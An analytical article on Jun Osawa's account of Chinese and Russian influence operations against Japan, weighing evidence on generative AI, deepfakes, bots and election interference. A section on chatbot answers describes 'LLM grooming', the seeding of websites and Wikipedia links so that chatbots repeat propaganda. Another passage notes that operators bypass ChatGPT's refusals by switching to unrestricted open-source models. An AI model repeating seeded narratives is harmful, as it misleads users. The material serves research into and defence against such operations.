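# Jun Osawa on generative AI, deepfakes and foreign influence operations against Japan

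## Jun Osawa's work and his account of information warfare

Jun Osawa is a Japanese security researcher who studies the cyberattacks and disinformation that foreign states, chiefly China and Russia, direct at Japan. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose. States use it in influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shift opinion or behaviour in another country. Since 2024 Osawa has warned that these operations now use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. His warning builds on a wider theory of how states fight over what people believe, most of which does not depend on AI.

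### Career, research project and book

Osawa has spent his career in think tanks and government. In 1995 he joined the Tokyo think tank that is now the Nakasone Peace Institute, where he is a senior research fellow. *Jun Osawa*, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's profile of him, lists two periods at the Foreign Ministry, as an intelligence analyst (2004–06) and in policy planning (2007–09), and two at the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the cabinet (2014–16 and 2017–19). Since 2023 he has also directed the Office of Cyber Domain Awareness at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for computer security. He became a senior fellow of the Sasakawa foundation in 2024. In *認知戦どう戦うのか*, he told the student reporters Noguchi and Tsuda (2025) that the 2016 US presidential election drew him into information warfare in earnest, because he was surprised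 that false stories on Twitter and Facebook could, in his view, influence how people voted.

In fiscal 2023 he became chair of the Nakasone Peace Institute's *Research Project for Risks in the Information Sphere*, a three-year study with funding from the Foreign Ministry. Its ten members monitor social media and news, study Chinese and Russian methods, and compare other governments' responses. Two of them often appear beside Osawa in the project's publications: Takahiro Tsuchiya, an associate professor at Kyoto University of Advanced Science, and Tomoko Nagasako, a researcher at the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Nagasako works there in the office that Osawa directs, according to the institute's list of speakers, so her agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

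The project has often briefed government. The Nakasone Peace Institute's fiscal 2024 performance report to the ministry, *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書*, lists seven briefings to the Cabinet Secretariat that year, five to the Defence Ministry, four to the Foreign Ministry and four to the Diet and political parties. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation states that its recommendations on information warfare and active cyber defence entered Japan's National Security Strategy. Active cyber defence is the policy of monitoring communications data for attacks, identifying attackers and acting before serious damage occurs. Both organisations are describing their own influence, and the institute was writing to its funder. The institute did, however, admit when reporting on fiscal 2023 that study sessions had started late because the chairman was too busy writing, lecturing and appearing in the media.

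In January 2025 Osawa, Nagasako and the intelligence historian Ken Kotani published a book whose Japanese title presents conspiracy theories as a strategic weapon of the social media age. It is about cognitive warfare, the term that Osawa and many Japanese analysts use for a state's attempts to weaken an opponent by changing what its people believe. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute, the book's new findings include an explanation of how China and Russia combine cognitive and cyber attacks, and a description of how disinformation spreads in Japan's digital space. The book also examines the psychology that leads people to accept conspiracy theories, which matters to the argument because a foreign state gains little from a false story that nobody is inclined to believe.

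### A war that starts in peacetime

Osawa (2024) opens *Democratic Elections Under Challenge in Digital Age* with a ballpoint pen that staff of a non-profit group gave him in Belgrade in December 2000, just after Slobodan Milošević fell from power. The pen carried an invitation to an opposition rally, and people in the city said that American support had paid for it. Pro-Russian governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan fell in the next five years. Osawa argues that these "colour revolutions" showed the Russian military that outside support could help to change a regime without force, and that this changed its idea of modern war.

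Osawa uses "information warfare" as a near-synonym of "cognitive warfare" and argues that it starts long before any shooting. *The New National Security Strategy and Responses to Cyber and Information Warfare* gives Ukraine as an example, dating Russia's campaign to discredit the country's pro-European leadership from 2014. Three waves of cyberattacks followed from mid-January 2022, before the tanks arrived. Osawa is less definite about China. He cites the Chinese military's doctrine of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare, and its newer aim of "cognitive dominance", meaning the power to cloud an opponent's judgement and sap its will. He concludes from these that it is "safe to assume" that China too has waged information warfare on its neighbours in peacetime.

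The Japanese government holds much the same view. Its 2022 National Security Strategy describes information warfare around Japan as constant and as blurring the line between peace and emergency. Ushiwaka (2026) quotes this passage in *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性*, a paper for the Defence Ministry's research institute. But if information warfare is constant, any hostile article or post can be taken for an act of war, so analysts need a further test to tell an operation from ordinary propaganda or a citizen's honest opinion.

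### Divisions and narratives

According to Osawa, the attacker looks for a historical division in the target society. He explains the method through the Russian concept of "reflexive control", in which the attacker stirs up memories that already run deep in a society so that people interpret events in a way that sets them against one another. Osawa gives the example of Muslim immigration into Western countries, which Russia treated as an opportunity to stir up nationalism and help the far right. Russia's aim is to improve its own relative standing by making its opponent weaker and more divided, whichever side of the quarrel prevails.

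This explains why Osawa gives so much attention to narratives, the storylines that a state promotes over time and that individual false items support. His clearest example is from Taiwan, where one standing narrative was that the island's military is weak. In April 2023, during a Chinese exercise, a story spread on TikTok, Facebook and LINE that a missile had crossed Taiwan's airspace and the military had failed to detect it. A companion narrative held that the United States would not come to Taiwan's defence. To support it, somebody posted an invented report, attributed to an Australian news site, that an American carrier group had orders to retreat towards Japan at full speed. A fact-checker can refute both stories and still leave the narratives intact. Osawa made the same point to Noguchi and Tsuda, saying that checking false items one by one used to be enough, but that lies now pile up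 until they change a society's perception.

Some specialists think this attention is misplaced. Kazuki Ichida, a visiting researcher at Meiji University's cybersecurity institute, examined 507 reports on cognitive warfare from 13 Western organisations for Newsweek Japan's *認知戦の専門家は「幻」と戦っている* (2026). He found that most experts concentrate on narratives and on naming the sender, and overlook the money, automated accounts and amplification networks that make an operation possible. The criticism applies only partly to Osawa. He puts narratives at the centre, but at a project session in July 2024 he also told analysts to watch the tools and routes by which a story spreads, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's *China's Information Warfare* (2024).

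Osawa's mechanism needs existing divisions to exploit, so its force in Japan depends a good deal on how divided the country is. Aoi, Innes and colleagues, in *Japan’s ‘Free and Open Indo-Pacific’ and Russian and Chinese Information Influence*, note that earlier studies found Japan unusually resistant to foreign influence. Those studies pointed to a cohesive society, a few dominant newspaper and television groups, and surveys in which some 85 to 90 per cent of Japanese viewed China and Russia unfavourably. Aoi and colleagues add that this resistance may be weakening, and mention the strong result of the populist party Sanseito in the upper house election of July 2025.

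### Joining false stories to cyberattacks

Osawa's most distinctive claim is that disinformation is only part of the attack. He prefers the term "information-manipulation cyberattack", which the project uses for disinformation as a type of cyberattack, often combined with hacking or service disruption. He argues that anyone who watches only for false content will misread the whole operation. The term also reflects an institutional complaint he made in the July 2024 session, that Japan gives cognitive warfare and cyber warfare to separate authorities while China and Russia use the two together.

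For Russia, Osawa takes four methods from the 2021 annual report of Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service:

- breaking into news sites to publish false stories there;
- stealing confidential material and leaking it;
- blocking media and government websites with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which overload a server with traffic;
- defacing public websites, which cuts off accurate information and damages trust in the institutions that run them.

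He sets these beside three methods that he associates with the 2016 US election and Brexit referendum. Organised commenters, or trolls, spread false news on social media; the state outlets RT and Sputnik posed as neutral media; and hackers broke into election systems, more to discredit the vote than to interfere with it. The 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee shows why he wants the wider category. Two hacking groups with ties to Russian intelligence separately broke into the committee's network. The emails then appeared on WikiLeaks, and the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned. The damage came from the party's own emails, so no search for fabricated stories would have caught the operation.

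His list for China comes from the 2021 defence report of Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, and it looks rather different:

- propaganda abroad through official media and outlets that China controls by investment;
- mass posting by nationalist sympathisers;
- content farms, websites that turn out cheap articles in bulk;
- local collaborators who pass on material for a particular purpose.

The four do not include cyberattacks, which Osawa covers through actual events, especially the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. During the Chinese exercises around the visit, attackers blocked public websites, changed the messages on digital billboards and hijacked commercial broadcasters to show fake footage.

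The Japanese example in the same essay is weaker. On 6 September 2022, during a large Russian exercise in the Far East, an apparent DDoS attack made the government's e-Gov portal hard to reach. The local tax portal and the sites of the education ministry and the Imperial Household Agency also had trouble, as did some banks, card companies and subways. Osawa mentions no false story accompanying the disruption. It counts as information manipulation under his definition because the government cannot inform the public through a blocked site, but it does not show the combination of methods that makes the category useful.

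### Timing, and the Fukushima water dispute

The remaining element is timing. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute, Osawa drew on discussions with American researchers for the idea that centralised dictatorships such as Russia and China start from a narrative that favours their position and use diplomatic events to push it. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *DDoS attacks during the G7 Summit*, he applies this idea to cyberattacks and false stories around the 2024 G7 summit and a Tokyo conference on Ukraine.

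His colleague Mariko Yasue found a related pattern in stories about Okinawa, the island prefecture that hosts most of the American bases in Japan. In June 2023 the *People's Daily* prominently reported remarks by Xi Jinping on the historical ties between Fujian province and Ryukyu, the old kingdom in those islands. Chinese online media then falsely reported that Okinawa had unofficially decided to take back the name Ryukyu, and Chinese-language accounts abroad spread the story. A leader's remarks, rather than a summit, triggered it, so "diplomatic event" may be too narrow a description of what sets off such stories.

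Aoi and colleagues provide an independent check on Osawa's description. They monitored Russian and Chinese messaging around four summits in 2023. For the G7 summit in Hiroshima, they counted 157 English-language articles mentioning the G7 from Chinese state outlets and 146 from Russian ones. Russian coverage peaked during the summit, and Russian officials had introduced several of its themes beforehand. Chinese outlets were more active afterwards and mostly responded to the G7's statements about China. Osawa's description therefore fits Russia better than China, at least for that summit. However, the monitoring covered only the days around each summit, so the figures cannot show whether messaging increases at such times or stays at its usual level.

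Osawa applies these elements to Japan in his account of the Fukushima dispute. On 24 August 2023, Japan began releasing treated water from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea, despite strong objections from Beijing. According to the July 2024 summary by the Nakasone Peace Institute, Osawa suspects that a campaign by the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department, which supervises propaganda and the media, provoked the controversy. He also believes the campaign combined disinformation with cyberattacks, though the summary identifies no particular attack over the water. Elsewhere, Osawa cites a finding by South Korea's intelligence service that Chinese companies ran 38 fake Korean news sites, whose stories included a claim that the release would devastate food distribution in South Korea. He interprets this as an attempt to damage the improving relations between Tokyo and Seoul.

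Part of this has independent support. Aoi and colleagues found that the water was the main theme of Chinese state-linked messaging around the ASEAN summit in September 2023, and that inauthentic accounts amplified the criticism. Japan's Foreign Ministry has publicised two false stories about the release, one about an alleged ministry document and one about an alleged meeting with a senior official, but has not publicly said who was behind either. One would expect a concerted run of articles in state media if the Publicity Department gave the orders, but also if the outlets were following open government policy, and Premier Li Qiang did raise the matter with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in person. Chinese media also gave much of their coverage to protests that Japanese people were already holding. Osawa's own theory is that the attacker widens an existing division, so "amplified" would be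 a safer word than "provoked".

### What his case about AI depends on

Trolls, hackers and state broadcasters carried out nearly all of the activity in these examples. For generative AI, Osawa points to Storm-1376, a network with links to China that used AI-made content around Taiwan's January 2024 election. But the technology matters to his argument only if it makes operations more convincing, cheaper or larger. Deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show a person saying or doing something they did not, are the most obvious way it could do this, though perhaps not the most important.

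Osawa regards elections as prime targets for such content. A campaign can reach many voters without changing many minds, and Aoi and colleagues warn against treating the presence of manipulation as proof of its effect.

The last question is whether these operations can be traced. Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation, and with what confidence. Without it, the active cyber defence that Osawa recommends has no target. The team on his own project wanted to add video search to its social media database, because AI-made disinformation is so often video, but found that this would cost far more than the grant.

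## What Osawa says generative AI changes

Osawa made his most direct statement about AI at a forum that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper held in Tokyo in March 2025. According to the student reporter Tsuda, he said that progress in generative AI lets people make and spread more skilful disinformation in greater volume, and that disinformation is gaining influence as a result. The evidence for greater skill and volume is much stronger than the evidence for greater influence. His remark did not cover cost or language, although both matter in Japan, where a foreign propagandist must first get the Japanese right. His colleague Nagasako made most of the argument about cost and language.

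### Cheaper text, images and presenters

In *情報操作型サイバー攻撃の脅威（３）* (2024), Nagasako notes that many AI services are free to start using and require no special skill. She writes that older bots, accounts that post automatically, repeated stock phrases and had no believable personality, so a fairly alert user could spot them. A text generator can write realistic posts for bots on almost any subject. Researchers identified one such network on Twitter because its accounts had posted ChatGPT's apologies for refusing a request. Nagasako points out that operators can filter out these messages or switch to an open-source model without ChatGPT's restrictions.

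To show how much false content generative AI can produce, Osawa cites an experiment with a publicly available model. In 65 minutes, the researchers produced 102 false health articles with invented patients and doctors and scientific-looking references. They also made 20 fake images in two minutes. The articles totaled more than 17,000 words, or roughly 170 each, so they were closer to short posts than to long reports. The experiment shows how quickly a few people could fill a set of websites, but because the articles were in English, it does not show how well the model would have imitated a Japanese writer.

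The better evidence on language is what operators already do. Nagasako told a project session in September 2024 that the Russian group Doppelganger was reportedly using generative AI to make large numbers of images in several languages, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's *Threat of Generative AI in Cyber and Information Warfare* (2024). She also described smears against Lai Ching-te, the ruling party's candidate in Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, and said that AI had made it easy to produce many variations of one meme. Slightly different pictures take a platform more work to find than identical copies, which it can find by simple matching.

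AI has also made presenters cheaper, since avatars require no studio or salary. Tsuchiya said at the July 2024 session that AI newsreaders had already appeared on 20 to 30 platforms in China. He cited a 2023 Australian Strategic Policy Institute report on attempts to spread disinformation more widely through foreign-looking avatars.

Generative AI also reduces operators' office work, which Osawa and his colleagues mention less. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how operators used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several social media platforms and managing replies, sort lists of usernames, and polish their work reports. They also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. OpenAI believes the accounts likely originated in China.

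A large volume of false content can do damage even if hardly anyone believes it, which is probably the best reason to take volume seriously. Nagasako's example is a Russian campaign that the institute calls Operation Overlord, whose operators spread false items and at the same time ask fact-checkers to examine them. The requests use up the fact-checkers' time, and the published corrections may carry the Russian narrative to new readers and give the impression that falsehoods are everywhere. Being able to produce fakes quickly helps such a campaign, because a fake can take seconds to make and hours to check.

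### Storm-1376 and Taiwan's election

Osawa's main example of state use is the AI content that Storm-1376 used against Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections in January 2024. He described the case in a July 2024 presentation, drawing on a Microsoft report from that April. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute, he called it the first time a state had used AI content to influence a foreign election.

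Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* makes a narrower claim. The company wrote that its own analysts had not previously seen a state do this, and they may have missed earlier cases. The claim also covers several groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Storm-1376 created content in two of the campaigns and amplified several other items. Storm-1376 is Microsoft's label for Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts, but the institute's summary of Nagasako's talk lists the two names side by side, so a reader could easily mistake them for two actors.

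The best-known item was a set of audio clips in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had left the race in November 2023 and endorsed nobody. Storm-1376 posted the clips on election day, and YouTube acted on them before they reached a significant number of users. A forged letter from Gou endorsing the same candidate had circulated days earlier, and Taiwanese fact-checkers had exposed it. The clips therefore used a cloned voice to repeat a false claim that the letter had already made. The voice may have been more convincing than the letter, but few people heard it.

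Storm-1376 also promoted AI-made memes that accused Lai of embezzlement and counted down the days until his party would lose power. The captions used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, so Taiwanese readers could see that something was wrong. The network made its AI newsreaders with a video tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. It had used them since at least February 2023, but their number had grown by this election.

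Microsoft's report covered this under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Microsoft judged that such content still had little influence on audiences, though it thought China's experiments might prove effective later. The institute's summary of Osawa's talk includes the growth in AI content but not this judgment, so anyone relying on the summary alone would think the case is stronger evidence than it is.

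Tsuchiya, speaking after Osawa, was more cautious about deepfakes. He said that people could still tell them from real recordings, and that fact-checkers had quickly exposed the one from Taiwan's election. He expected that people would soon need AI tools to tell the difference. He also gave examples of deepfakes aimed at audiences inside China, including TikTok videos of imitation Russian soldiers and a video that used a Ukrainian woman's face. After CNN reported on the Ukrainian case, the Chinese side responded with a video claiming that a supposed AI avatar was a real person.

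The part of Microsoft's report most relevant to Japan describes how Storm-1376 attacked the Fukushima water release in Japanese, Korean and English, with content that bore "the hallmarks of AI generation". Some posts accused the United States of deliberately poisoning other countries. The network and influencers with ties to Chinese state media uploaded three identical videos, which Microsoft thought might indicate coordination. This supports Osawa's view that a concealed campaign accompanied the official protests. Microsoft did not say how many Japanese people saw the campaign's content. In 2024, Nagasako believed that most deepfakes of Japanese politicians were pranks, with the exception of one about Prime Minister Kishida's support for Ukraine.

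### Producing more and reaching more

Osawa expects more disinformation to mean more influence. His reason is research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cited in a column on Japan's security strategy, which found that false news spreads faster and farther than the truth, especially when it concerns politics. He gives the example of the Russian claim of 25 February 2022 that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv. The claim spread rapidly, and late that night Zelensky posted a smartphone video of himself in the city. Osawa thinks that Ukrainian morale might have collapsed without the video.

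The MIT finding compares false stories with true ones, so it does not show that a typical false story reaches an audience, or that a thousand versions of a story spread farther than one. The Kyiv rumour gave people an answer to a question everyone was asking that day, and Osawa does not suggest that AI had any part in it. Nagasako mentions a later version of the same lie, a fake video of Zelensky announcing surrender. Such a video may be more alarming than a rumour, but it also spreads only if people share it.

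The closest test for Japan is a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model in mid-October 2025 to help discredit her, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user wanted to post and amplify negative comments, send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs, accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. Most of this closely matches Osawa's theory, because it exploits existing quarrels among Japanese people.

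The model refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators then searched for the hashtags and memes. They found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and posts on X and the Japanese art site Pixiv that mostly drew no reaction. The most successful meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the activity.

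This case also bears on the language argument. The first hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was awkward Japanese, and in November the accounts moved to a more idiomatic form. One meme had a Japanese caption under a Chinese title. The operators got the hashtag wrong even though they apparently had software that could write Japanese. The user's reports described a wider effort that ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. AI had not replaced human workers either, as OpenAI estimated that the effort used thousands of fake accounts and at least hundreds of people.

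A Russian case in the same report is close to a controlled comparison. An operator with links to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. But ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so the comparison cannot show whether people would have responded better or worse to human writing.

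Operators can also reach people through established news outlets. In another case, OpenAI found that a pro-Russian operation had little success on Facebook but placed articles on African news websites under an invented byline, "Manuel Godsin". This is closer to the danger Osawa describes, since readers see an article in a familiar outlet and have no reason to look for a bot. The articles took less work to write with AI, but an editor still had to accept them.

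The commentary *Misinformation reloaded?* argues that fears about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. The OpenAI cases support this argument about quantity, at least for social media. They are weaker evidence about quality, because investigators find clumsy operations more easily than good ones, and a company's reports on misuse of its own product tend to feature the attempts it stopped. But Osawa's claim that influence is growing needs positive evidence, which these cases do not provide. Nagasako warned that excessive alarm about influence operations could itself make people distrust elections and the press.

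### Chatbot answers as a target

View counts are a poor measure of an influence operation that does not need human readers. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Kazuki Ichida noted in Newsweek Japan's *ChatGPTの「回答」を操る影響工作が始まった* that the company thought the audience had been fairly small and that the infrastructure mattered more. Ichida is concerned that states and other groups now publish material so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. He cites a dataset of 672 reports on information operations, 422 of which do not mention the misuse of AI or the contamination of models.

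Osawa's 2024 account treats AI as the attacker's tool and does not cover this channel, in which the attacker wants to influence the AI system itself. In his interview with Tsuda, he said that people can no longer settle a growing number of questions by asking Google or ChatGPT, but he was advising students to think for themselves rather than discussing this kind of influence. By November 2025 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's newsletter on information warfare was covering the problem, reporting a British study in which 18 per cent of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-linked sources. The researchers asked their questions in five European languages, but not in Japanese.

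Specialists call this method "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train models on text from the web, and many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so an operator who fills enough pages with a narrative may get it into the model itself or into the search results. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites in many languages. Maiko Ichihara writes in *Japan’s Upper House Election Reveals how Russian Influence Operations Infecting AI* that the network's Japanese site republishes up to 250 items a day from Russian media and Telegram. She doubts the site is meant for people because it is so awkward to use.

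The network is most effective where reliable outlets have published little. 洪 (2026), in *俄羅斯利用AI打認知戰 西方國家強化媒體識讀教育*, reports that researchers found 1,907 links to its sites on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. Because chatbots rely heavily on Wikipedia, a link there can give a propaganda site a second way to get into their answers.

Proof that this changes AI tools' answers is harder to find. Ichihara cites an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about controversial news 35 per cent of the time on average. That rate covers errors from any source, so it can't be used to count those that came from the Pravda network. A clearer case came from Texas in October 2026. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a probably AI-generated video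 with links to Russia accused a Senate candidate of misconduct, and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Many users would trust those tools more than an unknown account.

Kazuki Jinnai, a vice-representative of the civic technology group Code for Japan, has tested how chatbots answer questions about disputes that matter to Japan. He published the results in October 2026 and discussed them with Daisuke Furuta for Furuta's newsletter *日本は「土俵にいない」* (2026). Questions in Chinese produced the most answers favourable to China and questions in Japanese the fewest, with English in between. The chatbots also tended to cite Japanese sites when asked in Japanese and Chinese sites when asked in Chinese.

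The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi often gave answers favourable to Beijing, while Claude and Gemini, from the American companies Anthropic and Google, very rarely did. When Jinnai asked Kimi ten times in each language whether human rights abuses were taking place in Xinjiang, it denied them nine times in Chinese and refused to answer every time in Japanese and English. Seeded websites are unlikely to explain such a sharp difference between languages. The developer's restrictions would explain it better, and publishing more in Japanese would not remove them.

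Japan has more control over the sources that chatbots can find. The Japanese government had prepared pages explaining its position on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and on the Fukushima water, and chatbots answering questions on these subjects cited government sites about 70 per cent of the time. On newer subjects, such as Takaichi's remarks in parliament and the charge of "new militarism", they hardly cited official Japanese pages, and their answers leaned towards China. Jinnai also found in August 2026 that Japan's foreign and defence ministries, NHK and other Japanese media were blocking AI companies' web crawlers, while China's foreign and defence ministries and its state news agency Xinhua allowed them. The Japanese ministries had posted no notice of the block, and Jinnai could not tell whether it was deliberate.

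These results don't show that a Chinese operation succeeded, because chatbots would lean the same way if China simply published more on a subject and left its sites open. But they do complicate Osawa's main Japanese example, the dispute over the Fukushima water. He suspects a large Chinese campaign in that dispute, and Microsoft found AI content about it in three languages, yet it is among the subjects on which chatbots were least likely to take China's side, even in Chinese. Jinnai suspects this is because the International Atomic Energy Agency had judged the release safe.

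## Whether foreign AI campaigns threaten Japanese elections

Osawa calls elections in democratic countries "prime targets" for Russian information warfare and notes that Chinese disinformation also appeared before Taiwan's votes. The threat to Japanese elections depends on whether foreign actors post material about them (presence), whether voters see it (reach), and whether it leads some of them to vote differently, stay at home or lose trust in the result (effect). Researchers have found signs of foreign activity around recent Japanese elections, but they rarely know how many voters saw it.

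### The American election of 2016

Osawa's main example of a foreign campaign affecting an election is the 2016 US presidential election. He writes that, "as a result" of Russia's disinformation, leaks and attacks on election systems, African-American turnout was significantly lower than in 2012, which hurt the Democrats. He also mentions the Brexit referendum and the French and German elections of 2017, but claims no particular effect on them.

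Turnout fell from 2012 to 2016, but that does not show that Russia caused the drop. The 2012 election is an awkward baseline because Barack Obama, the country's first Black president, was running for re-election that year and was not on the ballot in 2016. Osawa would need to show that people who saw more Russian material were less likely to vote than similar people who saw less.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. Nearly 1,500 Americans shared their Twitter account details and answered questions in April 2016, October 2016 and shortly after the election, when they also said whether and how they had voted. The researchers found no relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes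 in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

CSMaP's *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, a summary from the New York University centre behind the study, also reports that strongly partisan Republicans accounted for most of the exposure. This is a serious problem for Osawa's explanation, at least on Twitter, because these were not the voters whose absence hurt the Democrats.

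The study does not refute Osawa's claim about turnout. It covers one platform, while his list includes hacking and leaks, and a national sample of that size contains few Black respondents, so it could miss a small effect on their turnout. Eady warned against concluding that other parts of the Russian campaign had no impact on the election or on faith in its integrity. Still, Osawa's claim is unproven, though he states it as fact. Even if he is right, the example shows what trolls and hackers could do before generative AI existed in its present form, so it is not evidence of what AI adds.

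### Osawa on Japanese elections

Osawa's clearest comment on a Japanese election concerns the November 2024 race for governor of Hyogo prefecture, which drew attention to campaigning on social media. He told Tsuda that spreading support for a candidate online was starting to replace the work of traditional supporters' associations. He had also seen people spread disinformation to earn advertising money from the views, and said that domestic and foreign actors were increasingly manipulating information deliberately. He did not say that a foreign state had intervened in Hyogo. People who post lies for advertising money may behave much like foreign operators, so it is risky to infer a foreign campaign from the content alone.

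His project has since taken up national elections. The Nakasone Peace Institute lists a session on "foreign malign influence" on social media in upper house elections, but names no speaker and gives no findings. The evidence about the 2025 and 2026 elections comes from other researchers and can be used to test Osawa's general warning on cases he did not choose.

### Bot-like accounts in July 2025

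On 15 July 2025, five days before the upper house election, Ichiro Yamamoto, from the Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems, accused Russian bots of spreading false claims on social media. X froze the five accounts he had cited the next day, which suggests they had broken the platform's rules, but not that Russia ran them. Ichihara sees little point in formally investigating whether the account holders were Russian agents, because Russian operations rely partly on people who do not know they are helping, and intent is very hard to prove. She is probably right about individual accounts, but without some evidence of origin, a foreign campaign looks the same as a domestic one with the same opinions.

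Ichihara had run a small test on 2 July, when she shared a newspaper article about Russian influence operations in Japan. She had fewer than 5,000 followers, yet her post drew 533 comments and quote posts. Of these, 218 came from 94 accounts that she classed as aligned with Russia because several known troll or bot accounts followed them. This method finds accounts in pro-Russian circles but cannot distinguish paid operators from sincere sympathisers. The subject of her post was also likely to attract such accounts. She adds that Russia-aligned accounts often commented before the election on the risks of late motherhood, vaccine safety and relations with the United States. Those topics fit Osawa's theory that attackers exploit disputes a society already has.

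The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported a larger study by the cybersecurity company Japan Nexus Intelligence, in an article republished by Asia News Network as *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan's Upper House election* (2026). The company detected about 9,400 bot-like accounts, whose behaviour suggested automation, such as mass reposting within a short time. It picked out 170 that seemed more likely to be bots, based on their profile details and creation dates, and examined their activity from January to July. In July, 77 of the 170 spread certain claims heavily. Some of these accounts mainly circulated criticism of particular politicians or the positions of particular parties.

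A senior government official said that Japan had been among the targets of influence operations, but the company's head analyst said it was impossible to be sure whether there had been interference. The data justify this caution. An account that looks automated may belong to a Japanese enthusiast who reposts a party's messages dozens of times in an evening, and even real automation does not reveal who is paying for it. Political posting also rises in an election month, regardless of who is posting. The company chose the 170 accounts because they looked like bots, so the 45 per cent share may not hold for the other 9,000 or so.

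According to the company's report, the posts certainly increased people's exposure to particular ideologies, but the newspaper doesn't give the number of views. The posts' effect is also hard to judge from the election result. According to 笹田's *変わるテレビの選挙報道*, a Nihon University study of television coverage, the ruling parties won 47 seats, three short of their target, and lost their majority. The Democratic Party for the People, which promised higher take-home pay, and Sanseito, with its slogan "Japanese First", made large gains.

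Domestic politics explains much of this. The political scientist 村上 (2025), in *2025年参議院選挙における政党の政治宣伝*, treats the result as a continuation of the Liberal Democratic Party's decline in the previous year's lower house election. He notes that party choice in exit polls differed widely between users of different media, and that Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People drew votes from people who relied on social media. In 2024, Shinji Ishimaru came second in the Tokyo governor's race with more than 1.6 million votes after clips of his speeches spread online. Osawa therefore has reason to think that social media can matter in a Japanese election, but in these cases the campaigners were Japanese and people knew whom they were supporting.

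Ichihara thinks Russian interference has helped elect Russia-friendly candidates only in countries where pro-Russian forces were already prominent, such as Georgia and Romania. That would be hard to repeat in Japan, where large majorities view Russia unfavourably. An operation meant only to make Japanese people angrier with one another would not need a friendly candidate, but its success would be harder to measure.

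### The February 2026 election

The lower house election of 8 February 2026 provides more direct evidence of foreign use of AI. According to the OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, about 400 social media accounts linked to China used generative AI to make and spread disinformation, including images, about Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The entry classifies the campaign as having already caused harm by manipulating public opinion, but it gives no figures for views or changes in opinion, and its summary is labelled as written by AI. It is rather thin evidence that the campaign took place and does not show that it worked.

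Reuters described a smaller set of accounts in more detail. Maria Riofrio found 35 X accounts and nine channels on the blogging site Tumblr attacking Takaichi in the days around the election. Riofrio is a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington organisation that studies threats from American adversaries. The accounts accused Takaichi of corruption and presented her as an illegitimate, "cult-backed" leader who was taking Japan towards war. Riofrio thought they were probably part of the China-linked Spamouflage network. The Chinese embassy in Washington called her analysis groundless. Reuters does not say whether the accounts used AI.

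They drew little engagement. One post accusing Takaichi of belonging to a cult received two likes and just over 1,000 views. The wider network of at least 327 accounts sometimes did better. In early February, six accounts with fewer than ten followers each drew nearly 18,000 views with coordinated posts about Donald Trump and fentanyl, so accounts with few followers can still get thousands of views. But those posts were about an American dispute, and 18,000 views would be very few in a national election.

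Riofrio concluded that China has the political will to interfere in Japanese elections, which is a fair conclusion about intent if she is right about who ran the accounts. Takaichi still won the election. The attacks may have lost her some votes, since nobody knows how she would have done without them, but the known view counts give no sign that they lost her many.

### AI videos from inside Japan

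Material with no known foreign connection reached far more people. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* describes a YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics, which drew nearly six million views. It also describes a fake video of two party leaders beside a red, communist-style logo. The article does not link either to a foreign state, and explains them by noting that YouTube and TikTok reward whatever gets a strong reaction.

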